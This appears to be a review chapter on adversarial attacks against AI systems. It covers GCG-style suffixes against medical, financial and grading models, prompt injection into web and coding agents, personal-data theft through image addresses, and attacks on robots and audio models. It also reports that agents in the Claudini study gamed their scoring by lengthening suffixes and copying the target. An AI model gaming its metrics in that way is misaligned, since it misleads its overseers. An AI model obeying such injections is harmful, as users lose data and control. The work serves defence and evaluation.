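Adapting an attack to each new defence takes expert time, which helps explain why many researchers reuse old attacks. *Claudini* (March 2026, since revised) gives this work to AI agents. Each agent received 33 earlier attack methods, their results and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. In each of about 100 rounds, it wrote a new algorithm, ran it and studied the score. The agents designed the algorithms that search for attack texts and did not write the texts themselves.

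In the main experiment, the algorithms had to find 15 tokens that made a model output a random sequence of 10 tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss mostly reflects how well the algorithm searches. The agents worked on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of 25 earlier methods with a standard program, giving each method 100 trials. On Qwen, Claude Opus 4.6's best algorithm reached about a tenth of the loss of the best tuned method.

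The researchers then used the new algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which none of the agents had worked on. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 new instructions, the best algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. On the 8B version of the model, the best new algorithm reached 92%. Only the algorithm carried over between models, since each attack still used gradients from the model it targeted.

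A separate experiment tested attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests past the model, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mainly helped a search get unstuck. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, without the library of earlier methods, it ended with a loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12.

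The agents also needed supervision. One began breaking the rules to lower its score, for example by lengthening the suffix, but this did not help on unseen targets. Another found that it could reduce the loss by copying the target into the starting suffix, so the researchers told it to stop.

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated testing. The paper acknowledges that its attacks need full access to the model and contain little that is fundamentally new. Neither limit justifies skipping the test, because developers have full access to their own models, and a defence that can be broken by recombining old ideas was not tested well enough originally.

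When a defence fails a test on an open model such as Meta-SecAlign, the threat is practical, but outsiders may be unable to find or use the same weakness in a closed system. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, whether the model is open or closed, because an agent that mostly recombines known methods can miss an attack that a person would think of.

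## Experiments on medical, financial and grading decisions

Most of the experiments described so far test whether a suffix can make a model write something forbidden. When a model reads a scan, rates financial news or marks an essay, the main danger is a wrong answer to a legitimate question. Refusal training gives little protection against this, because a wrong answer, such as a report that a tumour patient's scan is clear, contains nothing the model is trained to refuse.

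A decision can also be easier to change than a refusal. A jailbreak has to make the whole opening of a compliant response likely, but a decision is often a single token, so the attacker only has to make another option more likely. In *FlipJev*, the October 2026 study of the commercial decision model Jev, a seven-token suffix moved Jev's answer about one email from 99% yes to 77% no.

Researchers can count such errors without a judge by comparing each decision with the correct one, but they must make sure the added text doesn't change the correct answer. For example, if the suffix says a company's profits have collapsed, a model that lowers the company's rating has made no mistake.

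### Medical models

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical MLLM is Vulnerable*, ran GCG on LLaVA-Med, an open model that answers questions about medical images. They paired scans with harmful medical requests written by GPT-4 and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. GCG succeeded on 80.6% of the requests, and altering the image with gradients succeeded on 72.7%. A method that chose at each step between changing the text and changing the image succeeded on 81.6%, only one percentage point more than GCG alone.

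Each search tested only about 100 suffixes (ten steps of ten candidates), compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. The high success rate after so little searching may mean that LLaVA-Med rarely refused in the first place. The researchers also tried the finished suffixes on four other medical models, and those models answered most of the harmful requests without any suffix:

| Model | Harmful request alone | With a GCG suffix from LLaVA-Med |
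|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo | 73.7% | 83.4% |
| RadFM | 84.5% | 96.9% |
| XrayGLM | 67.7% | 89.1% |
| CheXagent | 90.5% | 89.6% |

Some of the increase may not be real, because Tan and colleagues found that phrase matching substantially overstates GCG's success. The suffix also made RadFM's and XrayGLM's answers less related to the questions. RadFM's score fell from 0.448 to 0.293 on a scale that combines similarity of meaning with shared words. The researchers optimised a new suffix for each request, so the suffixes were not universal.

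These attacks targeted refusals, so they do not show whether a suffix can change a diagnosis. The researchers also tested the same four models without an attack, using questions that did not fit the image, such as ones that named the wrong type of scan or body part. The models declined between 1% and 9% of these questions, about the same rate as when question and image matched. A hospital using such a model would need a separate check for mismatched images even if nobody attacked the model.

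In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) made small changes to medical scans to try to cause wrong diagnoses. Their program, MedFocusLeak, marks the part of the scan that a doctor needs and leaves it unchanged. GPT-4 writes a wrong but plausible diagnosis, and the program draws it as text on a blank image. The program then adjusts patches of the scan's background until several freely available image models represent the scan much as they represent the image of the false diagnosis. Each pixel can change by at most 16 steps out of 255.

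The program also tries to draw the model's attention away from the diagnostic area by minimising

log(attention on the diagnostic area) − log(attention on the background)

This is about 1.4 when 80% of the attention falls on the diagnostic area and 20% on the background, and zero when the split is even.

A language model scored the altered reports, rewarding subtle changes to the diagnosis and penalising reports that confused the type of scan. On a scale from 0 to 1, MedFocusLeak scored 0.79 on the open model InternVL-8B and between 0.46 and 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where an older attack scored 0.41. In one example, the report mentioned a possible brain tumour before the attack and described the scan as normal afterwards. Three medical interns rated MedFocusLeak above two older attacks for how misleading the reports were and how well it preserved image quality.

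The results for GPT-5 are less clear. The paper reports a combined score of 0.408, the same as Gemini's, and gives 0.225 as the best score for an older attack, but its table lists another older attack at 0.330. The attack probably transfers to GPT-5 to some extent, but how much it improves on older attacks is uncertain.

MedFocusLeak runs 300 steps for each scan, so it is not universal. The attacker also has to alter the image file before the model reads it. An intruder in a hospital's image archive could do this, but a patient usually could not.

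In other medical studies, the attacker controls the prompt or the training. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, the attacker offers a customised chatbot with hidden instructions. The researchers used 1,200 patient notes to test whether hand-written instructions or fine-tuning could make GPT models discourage vaccination, prescribe more ibuprofen or order unnecessary tests. *BadToken (2025)* trained a model to add harmful treatment advice to X-ray reports whenever the image contained a trigger, which worked on 98% of 50 test images. A hospital has to check its suppliers to guard against both attacks. Neither study measured how well a gradient search would work on a model that the attacker cannot alter.

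### Financial text

Financial firms use language models to classify news and social media posts as good or bad for a share price, so anyone who can post about a company can feed text to such a model. Liu, Li and colleagues attacked this kind of classifier with a two-stage method called ChameleonAttack in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (AAAI 2026).

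The first stage searches through mixtures of tokens, as the methods that followed GBDA and PEZ do. It limits how many tokens each position may mix:

tokens allowed = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

With two wrong tokens, the limit averages about 7.4, so the program randomly allows seven or eight. With none wrong, the limit is one, which leaves a real token at each position. In the second stage, another language model, a fine-tuned T5, rewrites the resulting string as fluent text.

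The researchers tested four models (BERT, FinBERT, FinGPT and RoBERTa) on three collections of financial tweets, forum posts and news sentences. The reported 93.4% success rate is the highest single result, for FinBERT on positive tweets. Across all models and categories, reported success rates ranged from 84.5% to 93.4% for ChameleonAttack and from 58.1% to 78.4% for GCG.

The gradient search needs the model's weights. When the researchers replaced it with a random search, the success rate on FinBERT fell from 92.5% to 12.3%. They did not test the same suffix on many texts or on a second model, so the results do not show that the attack is universal or that it transfers across models.

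Rewriting the adversarial string as fluent text lowered ChameleonAttack's success rate only from 93.1% to 92.5% and helped it get past defences. A perplexity filter reduced its success rate to 88.0%, and GCG's from 75.4% to 60.5%. Adversarial training reduced the rates to 75.0% and 40.0%, respectively.

The effect survived rewriting, which also raises a doubt, because most optimised strings depend on their exact tokens and a paraphrase should usually break them. The new text may instead say something good or bad about the company, in which case the model's answer should change. The paper's evidence against this is an average similarity of 0.85 between the original and altered texts, but "profits rose" and "profits fell" can also score as similar. Human labels for the altered texts would show whether the correct answer had changed.

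The researchers also attacked nine combinations of stock-prediction program and language model. Accuracy fell by 36 to 53 percentage points, in the worst case from 89.4% to 36.2%. The paper calls this drop the attack success rate, so it isn't comparable with the 93.4%.

### Grading with a score

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and some organisations use them to mark written exams. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the score of any text. They searched on FlanT5-xl, a small open model, which gave each text an expected score:

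expected score = Σ k × P(k)

Here P(k) is the probability the model gives to score k. If it gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the expected score is 4.4. Their program used no gradients. It tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average expected score most, and repeated this until it had four words.

For news summaries, the search used 40 summaries of 20 articles. The researchers then took 80 other articles, each with 16 summaries, and added the phrase to one summary at a time. Without an attack, the average rank is 8.5.

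| Model giving the scores | Average score before | Average score after | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl | 3.73 | 4.74 | 1.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 9.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 10.46 |

On FlanT5-xl, the phrase moved nearly every summary it was added to into first place. It transferred well to Llama-2 but lowered scores on GPT-3.5 and Mistral. Phrases for rating dialogue transferred better, especially when the models judged how well a reply continued the conversation.

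Raina and colleagues also tried to improve their finished phrases with GCG, but this made the scoring attacks less effective. The average rank for summaries worsened from 1.03 to 2.42. For dialogue, it worsened from 1.07 to 3.56 out of 6, no better than the 3.5 expected without an attack. Part of this decline may have occurred because GCG can replace a good string with a worse one, so the result does not show that gradients are useless against graders.

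The researchers tested a filter that uses perplexity to detect the attack phrases. In one of the best results, the filter caught 85% of the attacked texts, and 79% of the texts it flagged had been attacked. But half the texts in that test contained an attack phrase. If only one in 100 did, about 96% of the flagged texts would not contain one, so an exam board could not reject scripts on this evidence alone.

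### Grading by comparison

Asking the model which of two texts is better gave more protection. Raina and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. On FlanT5-xl, the universal phrases raised an attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%.

Comparison may be harder to attack than scoring because the phrase has to make the model choose "A" when the attacked text comes first and "B" when it comes second. But when the researchers always put the attacked text in the same position, the attack became only slightly stronger, so something else about comparison must account for much of the protection. Comparison also requires many more model calls. Comparing every pair of 200 applications in both orders takes 39,800 calls, whereas scoring them takes 200.

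A more tailored attack can defeat comparisons too. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced JudgeDeceiver, which *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes as the first attack of its kind to use optimisation. It minimises

α × loss on the verdict + β × loss on the chosen letter + λ × perplexity of the suffix

The verdict is a sentence such as "Output (B) is the better one", and the second term gives extra weight to the letter "B". The last term makes the suffix read more naturally. The attacker cannot see the rival answers, so the program generates substitutes with GPT-3.5. It then uses a token search like GCG's to find a suffix that makes the attacker's answer win against them in every position.

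The experiments used 20 hand-picked questions, each with 50 rival answers. JudgeDeceiver made its chosen answer win about 88% to 93% of the time on two open models, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B. Plain GCG succeeded roughly 30% to 40% of the time, and its wins depended heavily on the answer's position. In one test on Mistral, GCG won 38% of comparisons, but only 8.6% of its attacked answers won in both positions. JudgeDeceiver's answers won in both positions 79% to 87% of the time.

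Each JudgeDeceiver suffix works for one question, so it is universal only across rival answers and the order in which they appear. That is enough for an attacker who knows the question in advance, such as a student with a take-home essay or a company bidding for a contract. The attacker still needs the model's weights, and these tests do not show whether the suffixes would work on a closed model.

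### Attacks without the weights

The *FlipJev* search needs neither weights nor gradients. In each round, Liu, Wang and Xiao keep the 16 best suffixes found so far and make 64 new ones by substituting, inserting, deleting or copying words. They rank the suffixes mainly by the probability that Jev returns for the wrong answer, averaged over ten documents. Most of the words come from a list of about 110.

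The finished suffixes flipped 43% of unseen documents on average, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate between 37% and 49%. The rate varied widely by task, from 10% on news topics to 67% on patents, and was 57% on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. On a safety task, one suffix made Jev approve 30% of the records of unsafe actions by software agents.

The suffixes could not change the correct answer, so these results are better evidence of real errors than ChameleonAttack's similarity score. The suffixes also depended on particular words in a particular order. Every type of alteration the researchers tried reduced the success rate to 4% or less. An operator might therefore stop a known suffix by rewording the input, though an attacker could search for one that survives rewording.

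Telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it did little to help. For five of the nine suffixes, this warning did not weaken the attack at all. The suffixes contain no instructions, so Jev could follow the warning and still reach the wrong answer.

Keeping a decision model's weights secret is therefore not enough to protect it. A company would do better to stop returning exact probabilities, because an attacker can use them to see whether a suffix is getting closer to flipping a decision. With only yes-or-no answers, the attacker could still count how many of the ten documents get a different decision, but would learn nothing from the many suffixes that flip none.

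Other attacks on graders also avoid gradients. *Turning Bias into Bugs* describes a program that edits an answer's style and uses the returned scores to learn which edits raise them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) samples short strings from the grader's own predictions. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, these strings produced a false-positive rate above 90%. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording raised the scores of wrong mathematics answers by up to 8% on average, and larger models were not much more resistant.

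### What the laboratory tasks leave out

None of these attacks was tested at a working hospital, lender or employer, where a person may review the model's answer. MedFocusLeak leaves the diagnostic area of a scan untouched, so a radiologist who reads the scan independently could still see a tumour. The review would help much less if the radiologist read the model's report first, or if the hospital used the model to decide which scans a person should see.

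Reviewers may also lack the time to check a model's answers. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* warns that busy clinicians may miss subtle differences between a model's answer and the guidelines. Clinicians can also mislead the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), all 21 models tested were more likely to include the correct diagnosis in their top three when given expert context, and less likely when given misleading context. Human involvement is therefore most useful when the person forms a judgment before seeing the model's.

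The experiments also leave out most input checks. A lender can replace free text with fixed fields, and an employer can look for text that is invisible on the page. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) proposes a detector that first uses visual rules to find possible hidden text in a CV, then uses a language model to judge whether each passage is malicious. The visual rules could find a hidden suffix like *FlipJev*'s, but the language model might not flag it because it contains no command. A visible suffix would avoid the visual rules, but a recruiter might notice it.

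Real candidates also have less information than these attackers. The same study assumes that applicants know employers use such models but cannot query them. Most known attempts so far are simple. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study that found hidden injections in around 1% of about 200,000 real CVs, often in text the same colour as the background.

The benefit of cheating also depends on how many people do it. *ResumeShield* cites controlled tests in which added self-promotion reliably improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them did it. Raina and colleagues altered one summary at a time and left the 15 competing summaries unchanged, which is the most favourable case for an attacker. If many applicants used the same phrase, each would gain less over the others, and the employer would have more chances to notice it.

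## Experiments on software agents and robots

A software agent is a language model that acts by itself using tools, which are programs that can send an email, query a database or click on a web page. A wrong output can therefore have consequences before anyone reads it, whereas somebody still has to act on the label when a model classifies a loan application or a scan.

### From text to action

*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how language model agents usually use tools. The model only writes text. A second program, the runtime, scans that text for a fixed pattern, such as a function name followed by values in brackets. When the pattern appears, the runtime pauses the model and runs the tool with those values. It then adds the result to the prompt and lets the model continue, normally without the user seeing any of these steps.

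When an agent calls a tool, the result joins the same stream of tokens as the user's request. If the tool fetches a web page, whoever wrote the page has therefore written part of the prompt, and an adversarial string on the page can make the model write a command that the runtime then executes.

Displaying pictures can serve as a tool for the model, though it hardly looks like one. Many chat programs show a picture whenever the model writes the picture's web address in a certain format. The user's browser fetches the picture from that address, so if the model has put the user's phone number in the address, the server's owner receives the number.

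Attacking an agent is harder than jailbreaking a chatbot in that the attacker has to control the output exactly. A chatbot that begins with "Sure, here is" tends to continue with an answer, but an agent's command does nothing if a bracket is missing. Refusal training, however, offers little protection against attacks on agents, because actions such as loading a picture or clicking a link are normally harmless.

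Universal strings are especially useful to attackers here, because an attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) needed several hours with standard GCG settings to find a string for one instruction on one web page. A universal string can work against every visitor whose agent uses the same model.

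### Any output in any context

Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, took reuse a step further. The three researchers, from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, split the injected text into parts:

trigger 1 + payload + trigger 2

The payload is the output the attacker wants, written out in full. The triggers are optimised strings that make the model copy the payload and ignore the rest of the prompt. Someone with a model's triggers can launch a different attack by changing the payload, without a new search. *Claudini*'s attacks on Meta-SecAlign, by comparison, aimed to produce a single fixed word.

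Liang and colleagues found the triggers by running an extended version of GCG on 5,000 examples built from ordinary instructions. In each example, they inserted the attack at a random point in the user's text. The payload was a wrong answer, an irrelevant answer in the right format, or the answer to some other question. Half of the payloads were in JSON, a format that other programs can read. They then tested the triggers on 800 new examples and compared them with a plain instruction to ignore everything else and output the text that follows.

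| | Qwen-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, exact output | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Triggers, exact output | 67.8% | 54.1% |
| Triggers, output begins with the exact payload | 71.6% | 63.0% |

The last row matters for agents because a runtime often reads only the first valid block of JSON and ignores whatever follows it.

Each model needed its own pair of triggers, and transfer within a model family was uneven. The Qwen-2-7B triggers produced the exact output 48.8% of the time on the newer Qwen-2.5-7B but only 12.9% of the time on Qwen-2-72B. The Llama triggers transferred worst on JSON, the kind of output an agent is likely to need. On Llama-3-70B they produced the exact JSON 19.4% of the time, compared with 25.3% for the plain instruction.

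In one of the paper's examples, a model that turns questions into database commands receives a request for customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses. When the request includes the attack, the model writes a command that erases customers' last names. The command was not run, because the experiment did not connect the model to a database.

The Tencent team presented a fuller demonstration at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2025. According to Conference Intel's *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (2025), a short summary of the talk, the triggers let an attacker run code on a computer through an AI coding agent without knowing the agent's system prompt. The summary's figure of roughly 70% is the success rate across prompts and payloads, not the share of coding agents that the team could take over.

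### Strings in web pages

Johnson and colleagues tested universal strings on a web-browsing agent built with Browser Gym, an open framework, and Llama-3.1-8B. Browser Gym converts each page into a text outline and puts it in the prompt, so a page's owner can hide a string from human visitors, for example with transparent lettering, and still have it reach the model.

For each of five real websites, the researchers optimised one string over 25 user instructions and tested it on 200 others. The string made the agent call the attacker's chosen function at least 83% of the time on every site. On a brewery-tour site, that function clicked a banner advertisement. The target output included the number Browser Gym had given the banner on that page, so an advertiser who places the same banner on many sites might need a different string for each.

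Some attacks failed on instructions with one obvious action, such as clicking the logo to return to the homepage. In other failures, the model began by reasoning about its goal and never wrote the target command. Attacks may fail more often against agents that reason at length before every action, though the experiment did not include any such agents.

The researchers also looked for a string that would work across websites. They imagined a malicious browser extension that adds a box to any login page, and optimised the string on copies of eight login pages. When they tested it on 11 new pages, the agent gave away both the username and the password on three, and at least one of them on six. With so few pages, the true rate for losing both could be between about 6% and 61%. The scenario is also weak, because an extension that can alter a login page can usually read what the agent types there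 without manipulating the model.

None of the strings optimised for a single website worked on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. Hofer and colleagues similarly found poor transfer to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Personal data from chat products

*Imprompter* is the clearest case of an optimised string working on a commercial product. In its scenario, someone who wants help with a job application copies a prompt from a prompt-sharing website and pastes it into a chatbot under their cover letter. The prompt looks like garbled text in several languages, and the chatbot's answer appears to be empty, but the model has written the person's name and contact details into the address of an invisible one-pixel image. When the browser requests the image, it sends those details to the attacker.

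Fu and colleagues attacked Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. They could not compute gradients on these products, so they optimised strings on two open models from the same developers, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion weights) and GLM-4-9B. A search usually took less than a day. Some searches started from a readable instruction, but those that produced the strings in the table below started from garbled text left by earlier searches. They adjusted the objective to obscure the finished string's purpose.

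The search used 24 conversations, and the test used 25 others. All of them were about job, visa and other applications, and invented personal details replaced any that had been removed.

| | Valid command | Share of extracted terms that were personal details | Share of personal details extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, readable instruction | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| LeChat, optimised string | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
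| ChatGLM, readable instruction | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |
| ChatGLM, better optimised string | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |

The last two columns cover only conversations in which the model wrote a valid command. If failed conversations are included, the optimised string extracted about 41% of the personal details on LeChat, compared with about 21% for the readable instruction. The optimised string did better mainly because it made the model write a valid command every time. Optimisation also hid the prompt's purpose from the person pasting it.

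The attack's success rate was 70.4% in the test on LeChat itself and 79.8% on the open model, which the researchers ran on their own machines. The paper's abstract gives nearly 80% for LeChat, and Black Hat MEA's *An AI prompt that extracts personal data from chatbots* repeats that figure. Both measured rates somewhat understate the attack's success, because the string also included a request for the subject of the conversation and the scoring counted the subject as an error.

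Another string made ChatGLM write a valid command 96% of the time but extracted no personal details. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model behind the product is larger than GLM-4-9B and quite different from it. An attack would be much harder without an open model closely related to the target.

The researchers told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. The company rated it as medium severity and four days later stopped LeChat from loading images from external addresses. The researchers confirmed that this worked. They first contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September and made several attempts to reach it, but the team had only just begun working on the problem when the researchers published in October.

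### Robots that take written instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning an instruction and a camera image into a short series of movements, then repeating the process with a new image. The instruction stays in the prompt throughout, so a string added at the start influences every movement.

In 2025, Jones, Robey and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes for OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. According to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026), adding a suffix once at the start could make the model produce a chosen low-level action and repeat it over many steps while the camera image changed. A second white-box attack, described in *When Alignment Fails* (2025), runs several GCG searches in parallel, each aimed at a different weakness in how the model interprets an instruction.

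Making a robot repeat one action gives an attacker only limited control. To put a bowl on a plate, a robot arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, and each movement changes what the camera shows next. A string that an attacker optimised on stored images may fail once the robot moves and the camera images no longer match the stored ones.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore searched with the robot in motion. Suppose the owner's instruction is to put a bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate. The altered instruction must still read as the stove command and must not mention the plate. The search goes as follows:

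1. The program runs the robot once with the stove instruction and once with an open plate instruction, and saves the camera images.
2. For each image, it records the movements that the model would make under either instruction.
3. It generates slightly altered versions of the stove instruction, using GCG and other text attacks, and scores each by how closely its movements match the plate movements.
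4. It runs the robot with the best versions, adds the new images to the collection and repeats.

The main part of the score for one image is

max(0, d_plate − d_stove + μ)

Here d_plate and d_stove measure how far the altered instruction's movements are from those under the two plain instructions, and μ is a margin. If μ is 0.1, a d_plate of 0.3 and a d_stove of 0.8 give a score of zero, the best possible. Equal distances give 0.1.

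The researchers also derive a limit on how far the robot can end up from where the plate instruction would have taken it:

final deviation ≤ L × Σ α^(K−1−k) × ε_k

ε_k is the error in the movement at step k, K is the number of steps, and L and α describe how strongly errors carry forward. If α is 1.1 and there are 20 steps, an error in the first step can count about six times as much as the same error in the last. An attack must therefore imitate the plate movements closely from the start.

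In simulation, the attack changed only about two to five characters and made nine robot models complete the attacker's task in 83% to 98% of episodes. These rates cover only episodes in which the model could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. When asked plainly, OpenVLA completed the original task 76.5% of the time and the attacker's task 69.4% of the time. The attack also worked on a real six-jointed arm, where the success rate on the original task fell sharply.

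In one model, the researchers traced the effect to the activations at the misspelt destination word. When they replaced these with the activations from the correct spelling, the robot's first movements stopped resembling the attacker's task. Replacing the activations at words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference.

Each altered instruction is made for one scene and one starting position, so it is not universal. The attacker has to rehearse that scene with the same model, and must also intercept the owner's command, for instance by tampering with the software that relays it to the robot. A warehouse with fixed layouts and standard commands would be easier to rehearse than a home.

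The researchers then tried cleaning up the instruction before the model read it:

| Treatment of the instruction | Ordinary success retained | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Standardise character codes | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Remove irregular spacing | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replace with the nearest approved task | 94.2% | 7.4% |

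The last treatment suits a robot with a short list of jobs, but it would prevent a general-purpose robot from accepting new ones. An attacker who knew about the list could also look for wording that the software matches to the wrong job, and the paper reports no test of such an adaptive attack.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that some physical damage from robots is irreversible and that a defence has little time to work. The time limit is less serious for text, because software can check a written instruction once, before the robot moves, whereas it would have to check the camera images at every step.

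### Images and sound

Attackers can also search for adversarial images and sound recordings more easily than for adversarial text, because pixels and sound samples are continuous and don't have to be rounded to real tokens.

Fu and colleagues made an image version of their data-stealing attack against PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion weights. Six altered pictures made the model write a valid command in 82% to 88% of tests. The team did not try the pictures on a commercial product.

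Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, made universal sounds. A voice assistant of this type has an encoder, which turns sound into a series of vectors, and a language model that reads them. The attackers first had a speech program say the command they wanted and stored the encoder's output, H. They then looked for one faint noise, δ, to add to any recording x:

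minimise over δ: the average, over recordings x, of distance(encoder(x + δ), H)

The distance compares the directions of the two vectors at each moment in the recording. No sound sample could change by more than 0.02 (audio software usually stores samples between −1 and 1).

They tested the noises on Qwen2-Audio-7B with 1,000 recordings from each of three speech sets that they had not used in the search. An attack succeeded if the model's transcript matched the attacker's command exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation.

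| Command | Average success |
|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 72.8% |
| "Unlock the door" | 92.6% |
| "I will delete your data" | 91.5% |
| Random noise of the same strength | 0% |

For the first command, the researchers also accepted common misspellings of the name. Each noise works for only one command, whereas the Tencent triggers work with any payload.

The search needs gradients from the encoder but not from the language model. At the speed Ziv and colleagues measured, a full search of 30,000 steps would take about an hour on one graphics card. Many companies build on the same open encoders, so an attacker might prepare a noise without access to a company's language model. But the researchers tested only one model, and retraining an encoder may change how it responds to the noise. They also added the noise directly to sound files, whereas a loudspeaker and a room would distort it. They did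 not connect the model to a lock.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) used a short sound at the start of a recording to make two models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, give no output or perform a different task. Some of the sounds were designed to work only when the speaker was of a chosen gender or spoke a chosen language. On a public telephone service, such an attack could shut out one group of callers without showing up in tests with other callers.

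### What the attackers needed and what would have stopped them

| Study | What the search needed | Furthest effect in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Weights of the target model, or of a relative with less success | Model wrote a harmful database command |
| Johnson and colleagues | Weights of the target model | Agent clicked links and gave away login details |
| Fu and colleagues | Weights of an open relative | Commercial chatbot sent out personal details |
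| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Queries to the target model and rehearsals of the scene | Robot arm did the wrong task |
| Ziv and colleagues | Weights of the target's audio encoder | Model transcribed a false command |

Mistral's repair stopped LeChat from fetching the picture but did not make the model more robust, so the string could presumably still make the model write the picture's address. A company that wants to keep displaying pictures can allow them only from approved addresses, though Willison describes how this failed at Microsoft. Its 365 Copilot assistant allowed every address under the company's Teams domain, and one of those addresses forwarded requests to any other site.

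The same approach would limit most of the other attacks. A model that answers questions about customers needs permission to read the database but not to change it, so the command to erase names would fail if the model had only read access. An attacker who takes control of a coding agent gains little if the agent runs on an isolated machine with no passwords and no network connection. A browser agent is harder to restrict because it has to click on links. Fu and colleagues point out that Meta's assistant could use only a few approved sources at the time, which made it safer but less useful.

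Restricting an agent's actions does not protect the content of its answers. Liang and colleagues made a model misclassify animals in exactly the format its operator had asked for. An agent that sets its plan before reading any outside text could still pass a false but correctly formatted value, such as an applicant's income, to the next step.

Human confirmation would have helped in some of these cases. A person who saw the database command before it ran would probably have stopped it, as long as the program displayed the command itself and not the model's description of it. In the LeChat attack there was nothing to confirm, because chat programs load pictures automatically. A person asked to approve the robot's altered instruction would have seen the right task with a typing error. They would have been more likely to notice the attack if the robot had first shown where it was about to put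 the bowl.

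## What is seen in deployed systems

There is no known public case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone outside research using a suffix found with gradients against a deployed system. The closest is *Imprompter*'s attack on LeChat, which researchers carried out and reported to the company. The attacks that security companies and agencies describe are mostly plain text written by hand.

How much this absence shows depends on whether anybody would have noticed such an attack. If q is the chance that public records would reveal the attacks if they existed, then

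odds that they exist, given no reports = odds before × (1 − q)

If the probability that such attacks exist starts at 50%, a q of 90% lowers it to 9%, while a q of 5% lowers it only to 49%.

### Searching the web for planted text

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on public web pages. The data came from Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The search focused on static pages such as blogs and forums and left out social media.

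Google's researchers found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to improve search rankings and a few malicious instructions. One told an AI to email out a computer's list of user accounts and its login keys. The researchers saw few advanced attacks. Even data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025 were rare, which suggested to them that attackers had "yet not productionized this research at scale" (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*). But detections of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev.

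Google's search would probably have missed an adversarial suffix. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. A meaningless string matches no known pattern. Searching for improbable text instead would give the reviewers too many false positives to check, because a filter that passes 99.9% of ordinary pages would still flag 2–3 million of them a month. Even the pattern search returned many research papers and security articles that only discussed prompt injection.

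Many suffixes would also never appear on a public page. An attacker might put one in an email, a CV or a loan application. When a user jailbreaks a commercial chatbot, only the user and the provider see the conversation, and when someone attacks their own copy of an open model, nobody else sees the attack. A suffix that changes a decision is even harder to notice, because the lender receives an application with a few odd words in it and the model returns an ordinary-looking answer.

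So q is probably low for attacks on decisions. It should be higher for attacks that make an agent do something conspicuous, such as paying a stranger, because the victim has a reason to investigate.

### Attacks that people wrote by hand

WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 article from the security company ESET, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine to install a program that delivers further malware. The script's author had added a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which a computer ignores when it runs the script. This was meant to make an AI malware scanner refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET calls this an attempt, and it is unclear whether it fooled any scanner.

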